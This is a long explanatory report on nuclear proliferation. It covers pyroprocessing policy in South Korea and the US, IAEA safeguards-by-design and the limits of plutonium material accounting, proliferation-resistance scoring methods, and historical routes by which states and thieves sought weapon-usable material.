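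South Korea had also promised, in a 1992 declaration with North Korea, not to have any reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the agreement, but the South still considered itself bound by it. So when the US Energy Department began paying for joint research on pyroprocessing, by 2005 at the latest, it mattered whether pyroprocessing counted as reprocessing. *Reprocessing Revisited* reports that an Energy Department official said in 2007 that the State Department had decided it did not. In fact the State Department was still arguing about it, and had not let South Korea use the process on American-origin spent fuel.

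The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had built a laboratory for the first stage, which turns oxide fuel into metal. Lyman and von Hippel argued that even this stage amounted to reprocessing, because it removes the caesium-137 that provides most of the radiation around older spent fuel. The institute hoped to have a prototype commercial plant by 2025.

In 2011 the two governments began a ten-year joint study of whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, economic and acceptable on non-proliferation grounds. A new cooperation agreement in 2015 let South Korea carry out the early steps on American-origin fuel, but not the step that collects the plutonium mixture. The study finished in 2021 without leading to a commercial plant or general permission to reprocess.

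After decades of refusal, the United States said in a November 2025 joint statement with South Korea that it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there. The statement did not itself grant consent. The long refusal suggests that American negotiators never relied much on the difference between pyroprocessing and PUREX. If they had thought pyroprocessing's mixed product kept plutonium out of a government's reach, they would have had little reason to refuse a close ally.

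### The developers' replies

Supporters of pyroprocessing think critics judge the product without considering the system around it. They point out that a plant beside its reactors would not have to send plutonium by road. It could also recycle fuel quickly, while the cerium-144 was still highly radioactive. An Argonne paper assumed that fuel would return to the reactor 100 days after leaving it, and calculated a dose rate of about 10 sieverts per hour one metre from a new fuel assembly, ten times the self-protection threshold.

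Kang and von Hippel accepted that quick recycling could preserve this barrier for a time. But it would protect only fuel already circulating between a fast reactor and its plant. The first loads of fuel would probably come from ordinary spent fuel that had cooled for decades. If cerium supplied nearly all the radiation, the Argonne assembly would also fall below the threshold after about two and a half years in storage, and a reactor shutdown for repairs could easily keep it there that long.

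Putting the plants beside the reactors also conflicts with the advice to limit reprocessing to a few places. A world with hundreds of fast reactors on this model would have many small plants that handle plutonium, each controlled by its host government. Pochon thinks co-location could reduce the risks but would prefer a few plants under multinational ownership.

Another common reply is that workers would handle the material remotely, inside sealed, shielded cells, so insiders could not simply carry some out. One of the companies in GNEP also argued that pyroprocessing was easier to monitor because it handles fuel in batches, which operators can track individually. Both features would make theft harder, but the plant's owner controls the cells, and the product leaves without their shielding. Inspectors would still have to measure an uneven, highly radioactive mixture, and Lyman and von Hippel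 considered accurate measurement harder there than in a PUREX plant.

Baron and colleagues replied that without recycling, plutonium will accumulate for as long as nuclear power exists and then remain "essentially forever as a magnet for potential proliferators". Fast reactors could burn all but a small working stock. This argument gets stronger as the radiation from old spent fuel fades, and burying the fuel would not destroy its plutonium.

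But the benefit would come very late. GAO describes an Idaho National Laboratory scenario in which nuclear power grew to a third of American electricity and the country built three reprocessing plants, each able to handle 2,000 tonnes a year. Even then, fast reactors would have destroyed only about a quarter of the transuranics by 2100. A reactor burns only part of the material on each pass, so operators have to reprocess it repeatedly. In *Proliferation Relevance and Safeguards Implications of Partitioning and Transmutation Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, Buhmann and Kirchner (2018) warn that this creates long-term proliferation risks of its own, and that inspectors would have to track neptunium, americium and curium as well as plutonium.

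In the meantime, the plutonium would circulate in a more concentrated form. Transuranics made up about a fifth of the product in Argonne's example, compared with about 1 percent of ordinary spent fuel. Burning plutonium therefore raises the risk for a century or more in order to lower it afterwards, and the later reduction depends on future governments completing the programme. A programme that stopped halfway, as Britain's did, would leave a stockpile.

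### The American revival

Nearly every claim about these processes depends on what they are compared with. A country that already uses PUREX would reduce its proliferation risk a little by switching to one of them. The United States and South Korea store their spent fuel, so any kind of reprocessing would make their plutonium easier to get. GAO judged that even the advanced processes it preferred to PUREX were riskier than direct disposal.

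American companies are nevertheless returning to the idea, with the Trump administration's support. Oklo announced in September 2025 that it would build a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to turn used fuel into metal fuel for fast reactors. The plant is the first part of a project costing up to $1.68 billion, and Oklo plans to use the electrochemical methods that Argonne developed. Another start-up, Curio, is developing a process called NuCycle, which it says will never produce a stream of pure plutonium.

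The commercial case has improved since GNEP. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Used nuclear fuel recycling* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that demand for uranium and HALEU is rising, that recycling can also supply valuable metals and medical isotopes, and that pyroprocessing is simpler and more modular than PUREX. It also says developers project lower costs. Pochon is sympathetic but more cautious. Nobody has tried pyroprocessing on an industrial scale, and its batch process is harder to scale up and could produce more waste.

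Pochon estimates that electricity from a full system of reprocessing and fast reactors would cost 3 to 10 percent more than electricity from reactors that use their fuel once. The two would cost about the same if the price of uranium roughly doubled from its June 2026 level of $85 a pound. The estimate assumes that a fast reactor costs only 20 percent more to build and run than an ordinary one, and few countries have enough experience with fast reactors to check that.

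Most of the used fuel available to American recyclers has been out of the reactor for many years, so almost all of its cerium-144 has decayed. Unless the NRC changes its rules, a company that extracts a bomb's worth of plutonium from that fuel will need the same security as a PUREX plant, whatever else it leaves mixed with the plutonium.

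## Designing plants for inspection and scoring their resistance

Barriers such as mixed plutonium products have "limited international safeguards value", according to the IAEA's 2019 guide *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*. The guide focuses instead on building plants so that inspectors can easily see what the owner is doing. Other specialists have tried to score how well each design resists misuse, so that governments can compare designs before choosing one.

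### What inspectors need from a building

Safeguards-by-design means planning for inspectors' needs before construction starts, so that designers and inspectors talk while changes are still cheap. It is voluntary, but most states already have to send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear plant.

Many of the features are mundane. A seal on a hatch is useless if someone can remove the whole fitting and put it back, so the IAEA wants attachment points to be part of the structure rather than welded on later. Cameras need constant light, a view that no crane will block, and power that stays on when the operator shuts down machines for maintenance. Keeping water pipes and electrical panels away from the nuclear material gives fewer workers a reason to go near it, so inspectors have fewer visits to account for.

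Other features make the plutonium easier to measure. Inspectors want tanks whose volume they can check and whose contents mix well enough for a small sample to represent the whole. They also want pipes that drain into a few such tanks for an inventory.

Parts of a reprocessing plant become too radioactive to enter once it starts up, so inspectors have to trace the pipes beforehand. They photograph the concrete as workers pour it. They can also scan a room with a laser and compare later scans with the first to find pipework that has moved.

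A large plant also produces more samples than anyone wants to ship abroad, so at Rokkasho the IAEA shares an on-site laboratory with Japan's Nuclear Material Control Centre. This gives faster results and saves the operator work. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, objected that sharing a laboratory creates opportunities for tampering. He described the IAEA's partner as the plant operator, whereas the IAEA describes it as a Japanese authority. If the IAEA's description is right, tampering by a dishonest company is less of a worry, but the arrangement still offers no reassurance about the Japanese government.

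Lyman also describes an expensive late correction at a factory in Tokai, Japan. The factory began making plutonium fuel in 1988, and powder soon built up inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. By 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. The operator could measure the residue in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore could not rule out a diversion even if the residue seemed to explain everything. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones cost $100 million and took until November 1996, when the unexplained amount fell below 10 kilograms. Equipment that trapped less powder would have avoided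 much of the dispute, though some of the expense would have remained because any plutonium plant collects some residue.

In 2008, NNSA launched the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative. According to documents listed in the Nautilus Institute's *US Global Nuclear Policy*, it was meant to rebuild US technical expertise in nuclear safeguards and to develop the methods and staff that the international system would need over the next 25 years. The IAEA has since produced a series of design guides, including *International safeguards in the design of nuclear reactors* (2014). The United States was one of 12 countries that helped with the 2019 guide on reprocessing.

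Small modular reactors would spread the same generating capacity over more sites, giving inspectors more places to visit. Some designs also make the fuel harder to count. In an ordinary reactor, inspectors can count fuel assemblies and check their serial numbers, but a molten-salt reactor has liquid fuel, and a pebble-bed reactor has fuel balls that move through the core while it runs. The National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023) urges developers of unfamiliar designs to give the IAEA information early. It also urges the US government to let the agency practise on American reactors, which the treaty does not require the United States to open.

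Some developers have started this work. GE Vernova, for example, has prepared a safeguards submission, with a plan for further action, for its small modular reactor as part of Britain's assessment of the design. A submission like this lets regulators raise problems before the plant is built.

### Why accounting cannot find a missing bomb's worth

Even in a well-designed plant, inspectors have to work with imperfect measurements. They check a plant's books with a simple sum:

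material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and waste − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing, the answer would be zero. In practice it never is, because the amount of plutonium in arriving spent fuel is an estimate, some of the plutonium sticks to equipment, and some leaves in waste that is hard to measure. Measurement errors also tend to be a percentage of the amount measured, so they grow with the size of the plant.

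At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly what Rokkasho was built for, an overall measurement uncertainty of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If the annual balance comes out 8 kilograms short, inspectors learn almost nothing, because the shortfall would often be bigger even if no plutonium had been diverted.

The loss that inspectors could detect with confidence is larger still. Suppose they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of catching a real diversion. To keep false alarms that rare, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty. For a real loss to trigger it 95 percent of the time, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 times the uncertainty:

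smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement uncertainty × plutonium processed

That is about 263 kilograms for the example plant. According to Lyman, Marvin Miller of MIT calculated 246 kilograms for Rokkasho in 1990. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within a month.

The obvious remedy is to balance the books more often, since less plutonium passes through the plant between one balance and the next:

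| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

(These figures leave out errors in measuring what is still inside the plant, which matter more as the intervals get shorter.)

Weekly balances meet the goal in theory, but a full stocktaking requires stopping the plant, cleaning it out and measuring everything, which takes about a week. Engineers therefore developed near-real-time accounting, in which instruments estimate the plutonium in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs. Hakkila, Dietz and Shipley (1979) thought that adding it to conventional accounting might meet the IAEA's goals at large plants (*The Role of Near-Real-Time Accounting in International Safeguards for Reprocessing Plants*). The agency had begun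 using it by late 1990, according to *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*.

Frequent balances help inspectors detect a sudden theft much more than a slow one. Someone who takes 8 kilograms evenly over a year removes about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. Inspectors can add up the weekly results. If the errors are random, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty for the year is about 11 kilograms. The smallest detectable loss is then about 37 kilograms, far less than 263 kilograms but still more than four significant quantities. If an instrument reads slightly high every week, the errors do not cancel, and most of the improvement disappears.

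Design can reduce that kind of error. A study in the NRC's public records recommended that a plutonium fuel plant measure the powder going in and the pellets coming out by the same method, so that a bias in the method would largely cancel. The study concluded that with several such changes, the plant could meet its numerical targets for detecting slow diversion. Using the same method is harder at a reprocessing plant, because the spent fuel going in is very different from the material coming out.

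The record of real plants is discouraging. In 2001, officials from British Nuclear Fuels and Euratom described near-real-time accounting at THORP as fully operational. The leak that later closed the plant went unnoticed for about eight months, and by the time the operator found it, the spilled liquid contained about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plutonium never left the building, and the plant's safeguards staff spotted the discrepancy before any safety alarm sounded. But an accounting system that takes eight months to detect a loss that large would not give much warning of a diversion.

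The percentages have not improved much either. Lyman found that the IAEA used the same 1 percent standard for reprocessing plants in 2001 as in 1990. In 2019 the agency gave 1 to 2 percent as an example of the error when inspectors take samples.

### What surveillance adds

Cameras, seals and radiation monitors give inspectors a separate chance to catch a diversion, though they do not reduce the 80 kilograms. A government that hides a diversion within the measurement error still has to move the plutonium out of the plant, past a monitored door or through a pipe that was not on the drawings. Inspectors can also arrive at short notice and follow the operator's own data on tank levels and flows to check whether the plant is running as declared.

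Specialists disagree about how far this makes up for the weakness of accounting. In *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011), the National Research Council's record of a workshop held that year, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, said he was very comfortable with declared plants. He thought inspectors should notice a change to an enrichment plant's design within a month, but conceded that diversion from a reprocessing plant is harder to detect. A study described in the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time.

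Lyman also raised a problem that better equipment cannot solve. The developers of the Rokkasho system said its success depended mostly on full cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. A government planning to cheat will not cooperate like that. It can delay access, dispute readings and blame faulty instruments. Even so, a well-designed plant makes such behaviour easier to recognise, because the operator has fewer innocent explanations when a camera stops working.

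### The Generation IV method

Inspection is one of many things that affect how well a plant resists misuse, and since the 1970s analysts have looked for a systematic way to assess them together. The best-developed method is the Generation IV International Forum's, which the national laboratories used to rank reprocessing methods in 2009. Robert Bari, who led that work, explained the method at the 2011 workshop. It borrows from reactor safety studies, in which engineers trace how a chain of failures could lead to an accident.

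Analysts begin by defining a threat, such as a government with capable industry but no nuclear weapons that wants to take one significant quantity of plutonium secretly from an inspected plant. They then break the nuclear system into parts, such as the fuel store, the process tanks, the product vault and the transport between them. For each part, they note what material is there, how someone could reach it and what safeguards apply. From this they draw up pathways, which are complete routes from the civilian system to material for a weapon, including any secret plant the government would need.

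Finally they assess the outcome of each pathway on six measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | How hard is this route for this government? |
| Cost | How much would it have to spend? |
| Time | How long would it take to get the material? |
| Fissile material type | How useful would the material be in a weapon? |
| Detection probability | How likely are inspectors to notice? |
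| Detection resource efficiency | How much detection do inspectors get for their staff, equipment and money? |

For each of the six measures, the analysts put the pathway into one of five categories. They do not combine the results into a total, according to the National Nuclear Laboratory's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection*, a British review of the main methods. A single score would average together governments with different priorities and describe none of them well, since a government that takes plutonium secretly cares a great deal about detection and may not mind waiting for years, while one that has openly left the treaty cares about time and hardly at all about detection.

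### INPRO and the scores for materials

The IAEA's method, INPRO, is more like a set of standards for a designer to meet. Its basic principle is that intrinsic and extrinsic barriers together should keep a nuclear system unattractive as a source of weapon material, and more detailed requirements follow from this. INPRO covers safety, waste and economics in the same way, so it suits a government planning a whole nuclear programme. The Generation IV method is better for finding the route to weapon material that a particular design resists least. The National Nuclear Laboratory considered it more developed than INPRO and perhaps somewhat less subjective.

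Material-attractiveness scores have a narrower purpose, which is to measure how useful a material would be to someone building a weapon. Bartley Ebbinghaus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that they draw on physical properties such as the amount needed, the heat it gives off and its radiation. Two analysts with the same data should therefore get the same score, which is rarely true of the other methods. Ebbinghaus wanted to use the scores to correct misleading claims, including the claim that plutonium from power reactors resists proliferation. But the scores cover only one of the six Generation IV measures, and they don't show whether inspectors would notice the material being removed.

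Some analysts want a single number for resistance. The National Nuclear Laboratory developed a method that multiplies the value of the material in a fuel cycle by how accessible it is. Its rankings agreed well with those of other methods, which is mildly reassuring, though methods that rely on similar expert judgements could share the same mistakes. The laboratory gave no credit for safeguards and security when comparing designs, whereas Bari's group had regarded ease of inspection as a very important part of a plant's resistance.

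### What policymakers did with the scores

The US Energy Department and NNSA had paid for much of this work, and in 2011 they asked the National Academies whether it helped anyone make decisions. William Charlton of Texas A&M University showed the workshop why a resistance score leaves so much out. The overall risk is a sum over every pathway:

risk = sum of (likelihood that a state tries the pathway × chance that it succeeds × consequences)

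Most methods estimate only the middle term, the chance of success. Suppose a new process halves a government's chance of success, but the country buying it is ten times as likely to try. With the same consequences, the risk is five times as high. The first term, the chance that a country tries, depends on its politics and fears, which can change completely during the life of a plant.

The officials at the workshop mostly thought in those terms. Richard Stratford of the State Department said the bottom line was international politics. When his office needed technical help in negotiating terms for Indian reprocessing, it asked the laboratories for a page describing state-of-the-art safeguards. The National Research Council recorded a complaint from Dunbar Lockwood of NNSA that people too often took "proliferation resistant" to mean "proliferation-proof". He worried that researchers were spending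 too much effort on the properties of materials and too little on where plants were and how easily inspectors could monitor them.

According to the National Research Council, the participants disagreed about the value of numerical scores. Some thought scores would make choices between fuel cycles or research projects more rigorous. Others thought they would mislead officials who did not see the assumptions behind them, and a few feared that a published ranking would show would-be proliferators where to look.

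In 2013, a National Academies committee found only a few assessments meant to guide research decisions, and no sign that decision-makers had cited them. Officials told the committee that the methods had revealed no proliferation problems they did not already know about. Some also disliked reducing a complex problem to a single score, or feared that the result would limit their choices.

The committee also criticised how analysts had applied the methods. They often collected expert opinions poorly or without documenting how, and did not test how much the results depended on uncertain inputs. The scoring could then look objective even though readers could not tell how much of it was judgement. For fuel cycles 20 or 30 years away, nobody knew how the plant would be laid out or which country would own it. The committee did not support a new or expanded research programme on the methods.

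In defense of scoring, Bari told the workshop that the insights from a structured analysis can matter more than the final answer, and that analysts should repeat the analysis as a design develops. The National Nuclear Laboratory likewise found that the real value came from experts arguing over the scores. The committee partly agreed. It thought the methods were useful for training, giving specialists a common vocabulary and finding where safeguards would do the most good. It also found that similar tools had helped other US agencies when the officials who would use the results took part in the analysis.

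The defenders could also have cited the comparisons of reprocessing methods, which were a useful check on the promoters' claims. Lockwood said NNSA's studies gave no reason to change American policy on where to put plants or how heavily to guard them.

For choosing between future fuel cycles, the committee recommended asking a few broad questions about whether a proposed cycle would be significantly better or worse than using fuel once and disposing of it. Analysts would go into more detail as the technology approached construction. But by the time there is enough detail for a thorough assessment, the developer may have settled the layout, and changing it to help inspectors would be expensive.

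## How states and thieves obtained weapon-usable material

Analysts who score a design for proliferation resistance have to assume which route to a weapon a government would take. Historically, few governments have used nuclear power stations. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have all built their first nuclear explosives since 1970, and none of them got its first material from power-station fuel. Low-enriched fuel would have stopped one well-documented plan, in Iraq, but most of the other programmes used plants that no change to civilian reactors would have affected.

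### The routes since 1970

The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) considered three sources of weapon material: commercial power systems, dedicated facilities, and purchase or theft. Bunn's country-by-country review, *Civilian Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2001), found that most governments chose dedicated facilities. The table sorts the main programmes active since 1970. It omits Israel, which got its reactor and reprocessing plant from France before then.

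| Source of material | Built weapons | Tried or planned to | Design measure that might have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from a research reactor | India | Taiwan, Iraq (until 1981) | Fuel that yields less plutonium might have slowed it |
| HEU fuel from research reactors | None | Iraq (1990–91) | Low-enriched fuel |
| Plutonium from a secretly built reactor | North Korea | Syria | None |
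| Enrichment plant | Pakistan, South Africa | Iraq (1980s), Iran, Libya, Argentina, Brazil | None |
| Plutonium from other civilian fuel | None | South Korea, Yugoslavia | Doing without reprocessing plants |

(Some countries tried more than one route. Argentina and Brazil also worked on plutonium, and scholars still debate whether Argentina wanted a bomb at all.)

Enrichment was the most common route, and civilian industry contributed mainly by supplying technology and pretexts. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology for Pakistan from a contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. His network later sold centrifuges to Libya. South Africa announced its enrichment plant and said it was for nuclear power. Brazil trained staff in an inspected programme with West Germany, then moved them to a secret military one.

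Enrichment is also easy to hide. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites work by Scott Kemp, a specialist who wants a lower enrichment limit, showing that a country with modest skills could build centrifuges by itself. Most countries that did so escaped detection at the time.

Pakistan first wanted plutonium, which Bhutto hoped to get through the French reprocessing plant. But according to Bunn, officials in the programme later told American experts that they had meant to use the plant for training and make the bomb material elsewhere. Training at a plant that kept its plutonium mixed with uranium would have been nearly as useful.

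The campaign against HEU had to account for the fact that research reactors make more plutonium when their fuel is less enriched. A 40-megawatt reactor running on natural uranium, as India's CIRUS did, makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, or one significant quantity. The same reactor running on weapon-grade uranium makes less than 100 grams, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU a year. The National Academies found that fuel enriched to about 20 percent makes these two routes to a weapon, taken together, least attractive. Such fuel would have slowed India, though an owner can still put extra uranium into a reactor to make plutonium. Canada agreed to supply CIRUS in 1956, before international inspections existed, and an American firm helped design the plant that separated its plutonium.

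Some power reactors have been part of weapons programs. France made weapon plutonium in reactors that also generated electricity, and chose their design partly for plutonium production. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power and the Bomb* points out that a 2006 agreement with the United States lets India run several power reactors as part of its weapons complex. Both governments controlled the reactors they used, and inspectors did not monitor them. No weapon is yet known to have been made the way Carter feared, with plutonium that a government took from inspected power-reactor fuel.

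### Iraq's crash programme

Iraq came closest to using inspected civilian material in a weapon. It had bought HEU fuel for its research reactors from the Soviet Union and France, and the IAEA inspected all of it. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government started a crash programme to turn this fuel into a bomb before the coalition forming against it could attack.

Iraq had almost 14 kilograms of fresh HEU from the Soviet Union, and 11.9 kilograms of lightly irradiated HEU and nearly half a kilogram of fresh HEU from France, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The French fuel was enriched to 93 percent. If the Soviet fuel was enriched to 80 percent, the limit for Soviet exports, the three batches held about 23 kilograms of uranium-235, just under the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iraq planned to take the fuel after the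 routine inspection of November 1990 and enrich it further.

Radiation would not have been much of an obstacle. The French fuel had spent little time in a reactor, and Iraqi scientists already had shielded cells, in which they had separated about five grams of plutonium, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the Washington Institute, estimates that the crash programme could have produced one or two weapons, but no sooner than 1991. The Gulf War, which began that January, stopped the programme.

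Inspectors then removed the material from Iraq. Aircraft carried out all the fresh Soviet fuel in two shipments in November 1991, according to a report to the United Nations. Iraq later told the IAEA that the last of its reactor fuel had left in 1994.

LEU would have defeated this plan, because Iraq would have had to enrich the fuel from below 20 percent and did not yet have a plant that could do so in time. But the protection would have been temporary. Iraq was secretly building enrichment plants that it expected to produce large amounts of HEU by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Once those plants were running, a stock of LEU would have given Iraq a head start.

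In 1983, two years after Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme. It thought Iraq's chances of getting a weapon by the 1990s depended on buying another large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was instead working on several enrichment methods, including one that used huge electromagnets and came from old technology the United States had declassified. Inspectors found the magnet parts after the Gulf War (IAEA Bulletin, 1992).

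### Iran and the 20 percent fuel

In the 1960s, the United States supplied the Tehran Research Reactor with weapon-grade fuel. Argentina later converted the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, so Iran no longer depended on the kind of fuel that Iraq had planned to seize.

By 2009 the reactor was running short of fuel, and Iran asked the IAEA for help buying more. Negotiators proposed that Iran send most of its low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for finished fuel, but the deal fell through. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for the reactor. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium.

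The conversion left Iran with a less dangerous civilian excuse for enriching uranium. Iran already had centrifuges, and a reactor that still ran on 93 percent fuel would have given it an excuse to make weapon-grade uranium. The National Academies' figures give a rough sense of how much this matters. A reactor needs about twice as much 20 percent fuel as 45 percent fuel, and bringing the 20 percent fuel to weapons grade takes about three times as much enrichment work. A country with centrifuges could still enrich either fuel to weapons grade quickly, even in a small secret plant.

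Iran had looked for civilian cover long before this. In 1994 it signed a secret protocol to buy a centrifuge plant from Russia, supposedly for its power programme, but Russia cancelled the deal under American pressure. A guaranteed supply of reactor fuel would have weakened Iran's argument in 2010, though probably not its interest in enrichment. In June 2025 Israel and the United States used military force against the Iranian programme, as the Belfer Center recounts.

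### North Korea's small reactor

North Korea built its own reactor at Yongbyon, which it called civilian, and separated plutonium for weapons from the fuel. Miller doubts that the reactor was meant to generate electricity. The government kept it secret for years, and satellite images from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to it.

North Korea began building a reactor in 1980. American intelligence spotted the construction in 1982 and realised in 1984 that the reactor was large enough to be well suited to making plutonium. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about the reactor until 1992. The agency concluded that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then.

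North Korea was building the reactor itself, so no outside supplier could have insisted on a safer design. The United States instead tried to get it replaced. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and an international consortium promised it light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor. These also make plutonium, but they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import or learn to make. Their construction began in 2002 and stopped the next year as the agreement broke down. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

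The freeze delayed the use of the Yongbyon reactor for about eight years. Diplomacy achieved this delay, not reactor design, since the safer reactors never ran.

### Thefts and seizures

Known thefts have been much smaller than the state programmes. Bunn counted several confirmed thefts of plutonium or HEU in the 1990s, mostly from civilian sites in the former Soviet Union, where security had been designed for a closed police state. The thieves were opportunists who had not arranged a sale to anyone building a weapon.

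In 1992, an employee of the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole 1.5 kilograms of HEU a little at a time. He knew where the accounting system was weak, and each theft was too small to stand out. Fresh HEU gives off so little radiation that he could carry it safely. Bunn thought it might be the only known case of this kind.

Police have also caught people trying to sell such material. In August 1994, German police seized 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport from a passenger arriving from Moscow, after German intelligence agents posed as buyers. That December, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU in a parked car in Prague. Investigators suspected Russian sources in both cases. Both seizures were far below a significant quantity, but sellers often bring only a sample.

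These cases support removing HEU and separated plutonium from sites that do not need them. When Bunn wrote, a research institute near Belgrade still held nearly 50 kilograms of fresh 80 percent enriched HEU, enough for a weapon, and employed many scientists from Yugoslavia's former weapons programme. Seizures are poor evidence of how much material is missing, because successful thefts go unrecorded. American intelligence agencies warned that Iran and Iraq had agents looking for material in the former Soviet Union, but no public record establishes that either country obtained any.

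### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses a collection of more than 2,000 peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to compare countries that received help with those that did not. Recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. According to the journal's summary, "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

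The article prompted a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's research had linked weapons to a narrower kind of help: transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs.

Miller instead asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek weapons. His data had one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000. The third column shows the number of programmes started, calculated from the rates he reports.

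| Country's power reactors that year | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Under the first definition, countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. Under the second, they were two and a half times as likely, though the difference was not statistically significant. The whole comparison depends on 15 events, so one doubtful case can change it. Iran is one, because construction of its first power reactor had stopped when, by Miller's account, the weapons programme began. (Bunn dates that programme to the Shah's time.)

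Miller then used statistical models to allow for differences in wealth, industry and security. He found no significant link between nuclear power and starting a weapons programme in any of the nine main models, and seven pointed towards a lower risk. In one of the two that pointed towards a higher risk, a power programme raised the odds by 40 percent, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

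Power programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Of the countries that sought weapons after 1954, four out of nine with a power programme succeeded, compared with three out of eight without one. Counting North Korea as having a power programme would change this to five out of ten and two out of seven, which would suggest a stronger link. With only 17 cases, neither result is strong evidence.

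Miller's explanation is that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes in 15 percent of its assessments of countries with power reactors built or under construction, and in 52 percent of its assessments of other countries. It also overestimated programmes far more often in the countries with reactors. Countries seeking weapons were under American sanctions in 29 percent of the years when they had a power programme and 9 percent of the years when they did not. The intelligence figures come only from declassified assessments, which may not be typical.

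Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors, which supplied India's plutonium and were part of Taiwan's and Iraq's plans. A country can learn the necessary skills from a research programme without depending on foreign fuel for its electricity.

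Some advocates of nuclear power say that it makes countries less likely to seek weapons. WISE International's *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections* correctly objects that Miller did not find this. He concluded that the overall effect was close to zero. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center makes the more basic objection that a country's opportunity to make weapons matters more than what other countries did in the past, which Miller's data cannot settle. Twenty-one countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without getting weapons, and some could make them quickly if they changed their minds.

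### Separating design from politics

Design was rarely the main reason governments gave up their weapons programmes. The United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea, and it stopped Taiwan's programme in the 1970s and again in the 1980s. Argentina and Brazil ended theirs after civilian governments took over and the two countries settled their rivalry. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Bunn (2017), in *Nonproliferation, nuclear security, and the U.S. role in nuclear energy markets*, lists American influence over nuclear trade alongside sanctions, threats of force and threats to abandon allies, and judges that this influence was often not the most important factor.

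Reactor design sometimes made that pressure more effective. In the 1960s the United States kept enriched fuel cheap, which encouraged countries to choose light-water reactors. Sweden had planned to make electricity and weapon plutonium in heavy-water reactors that used natural uranium. It switched to light-water reactors because they cost less, and then depended on American fuel that came with inspections. In 1977 Taiwanese officials advised accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Reactors that ran on natural uranium would have given the United States less leverage.

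To estimate how much design mattered by itself, an analyst would need to know what each government would have done with a different reactor or fuel. That is hard for three reasons. First, governments adopted several measures at the same time, as when they tightened both inspections and export controls after the Gulf War. Second, the countries that accepted restrictions were often those that wanted weapons least, so their restraint is weak evidence that the restrictions worked. Third, a government that loses one route can try another, as Pakistan did after losing its French plant and Iraq did after losing its French reactor. These losses probably delayed both countries, but nobody knows by how much.

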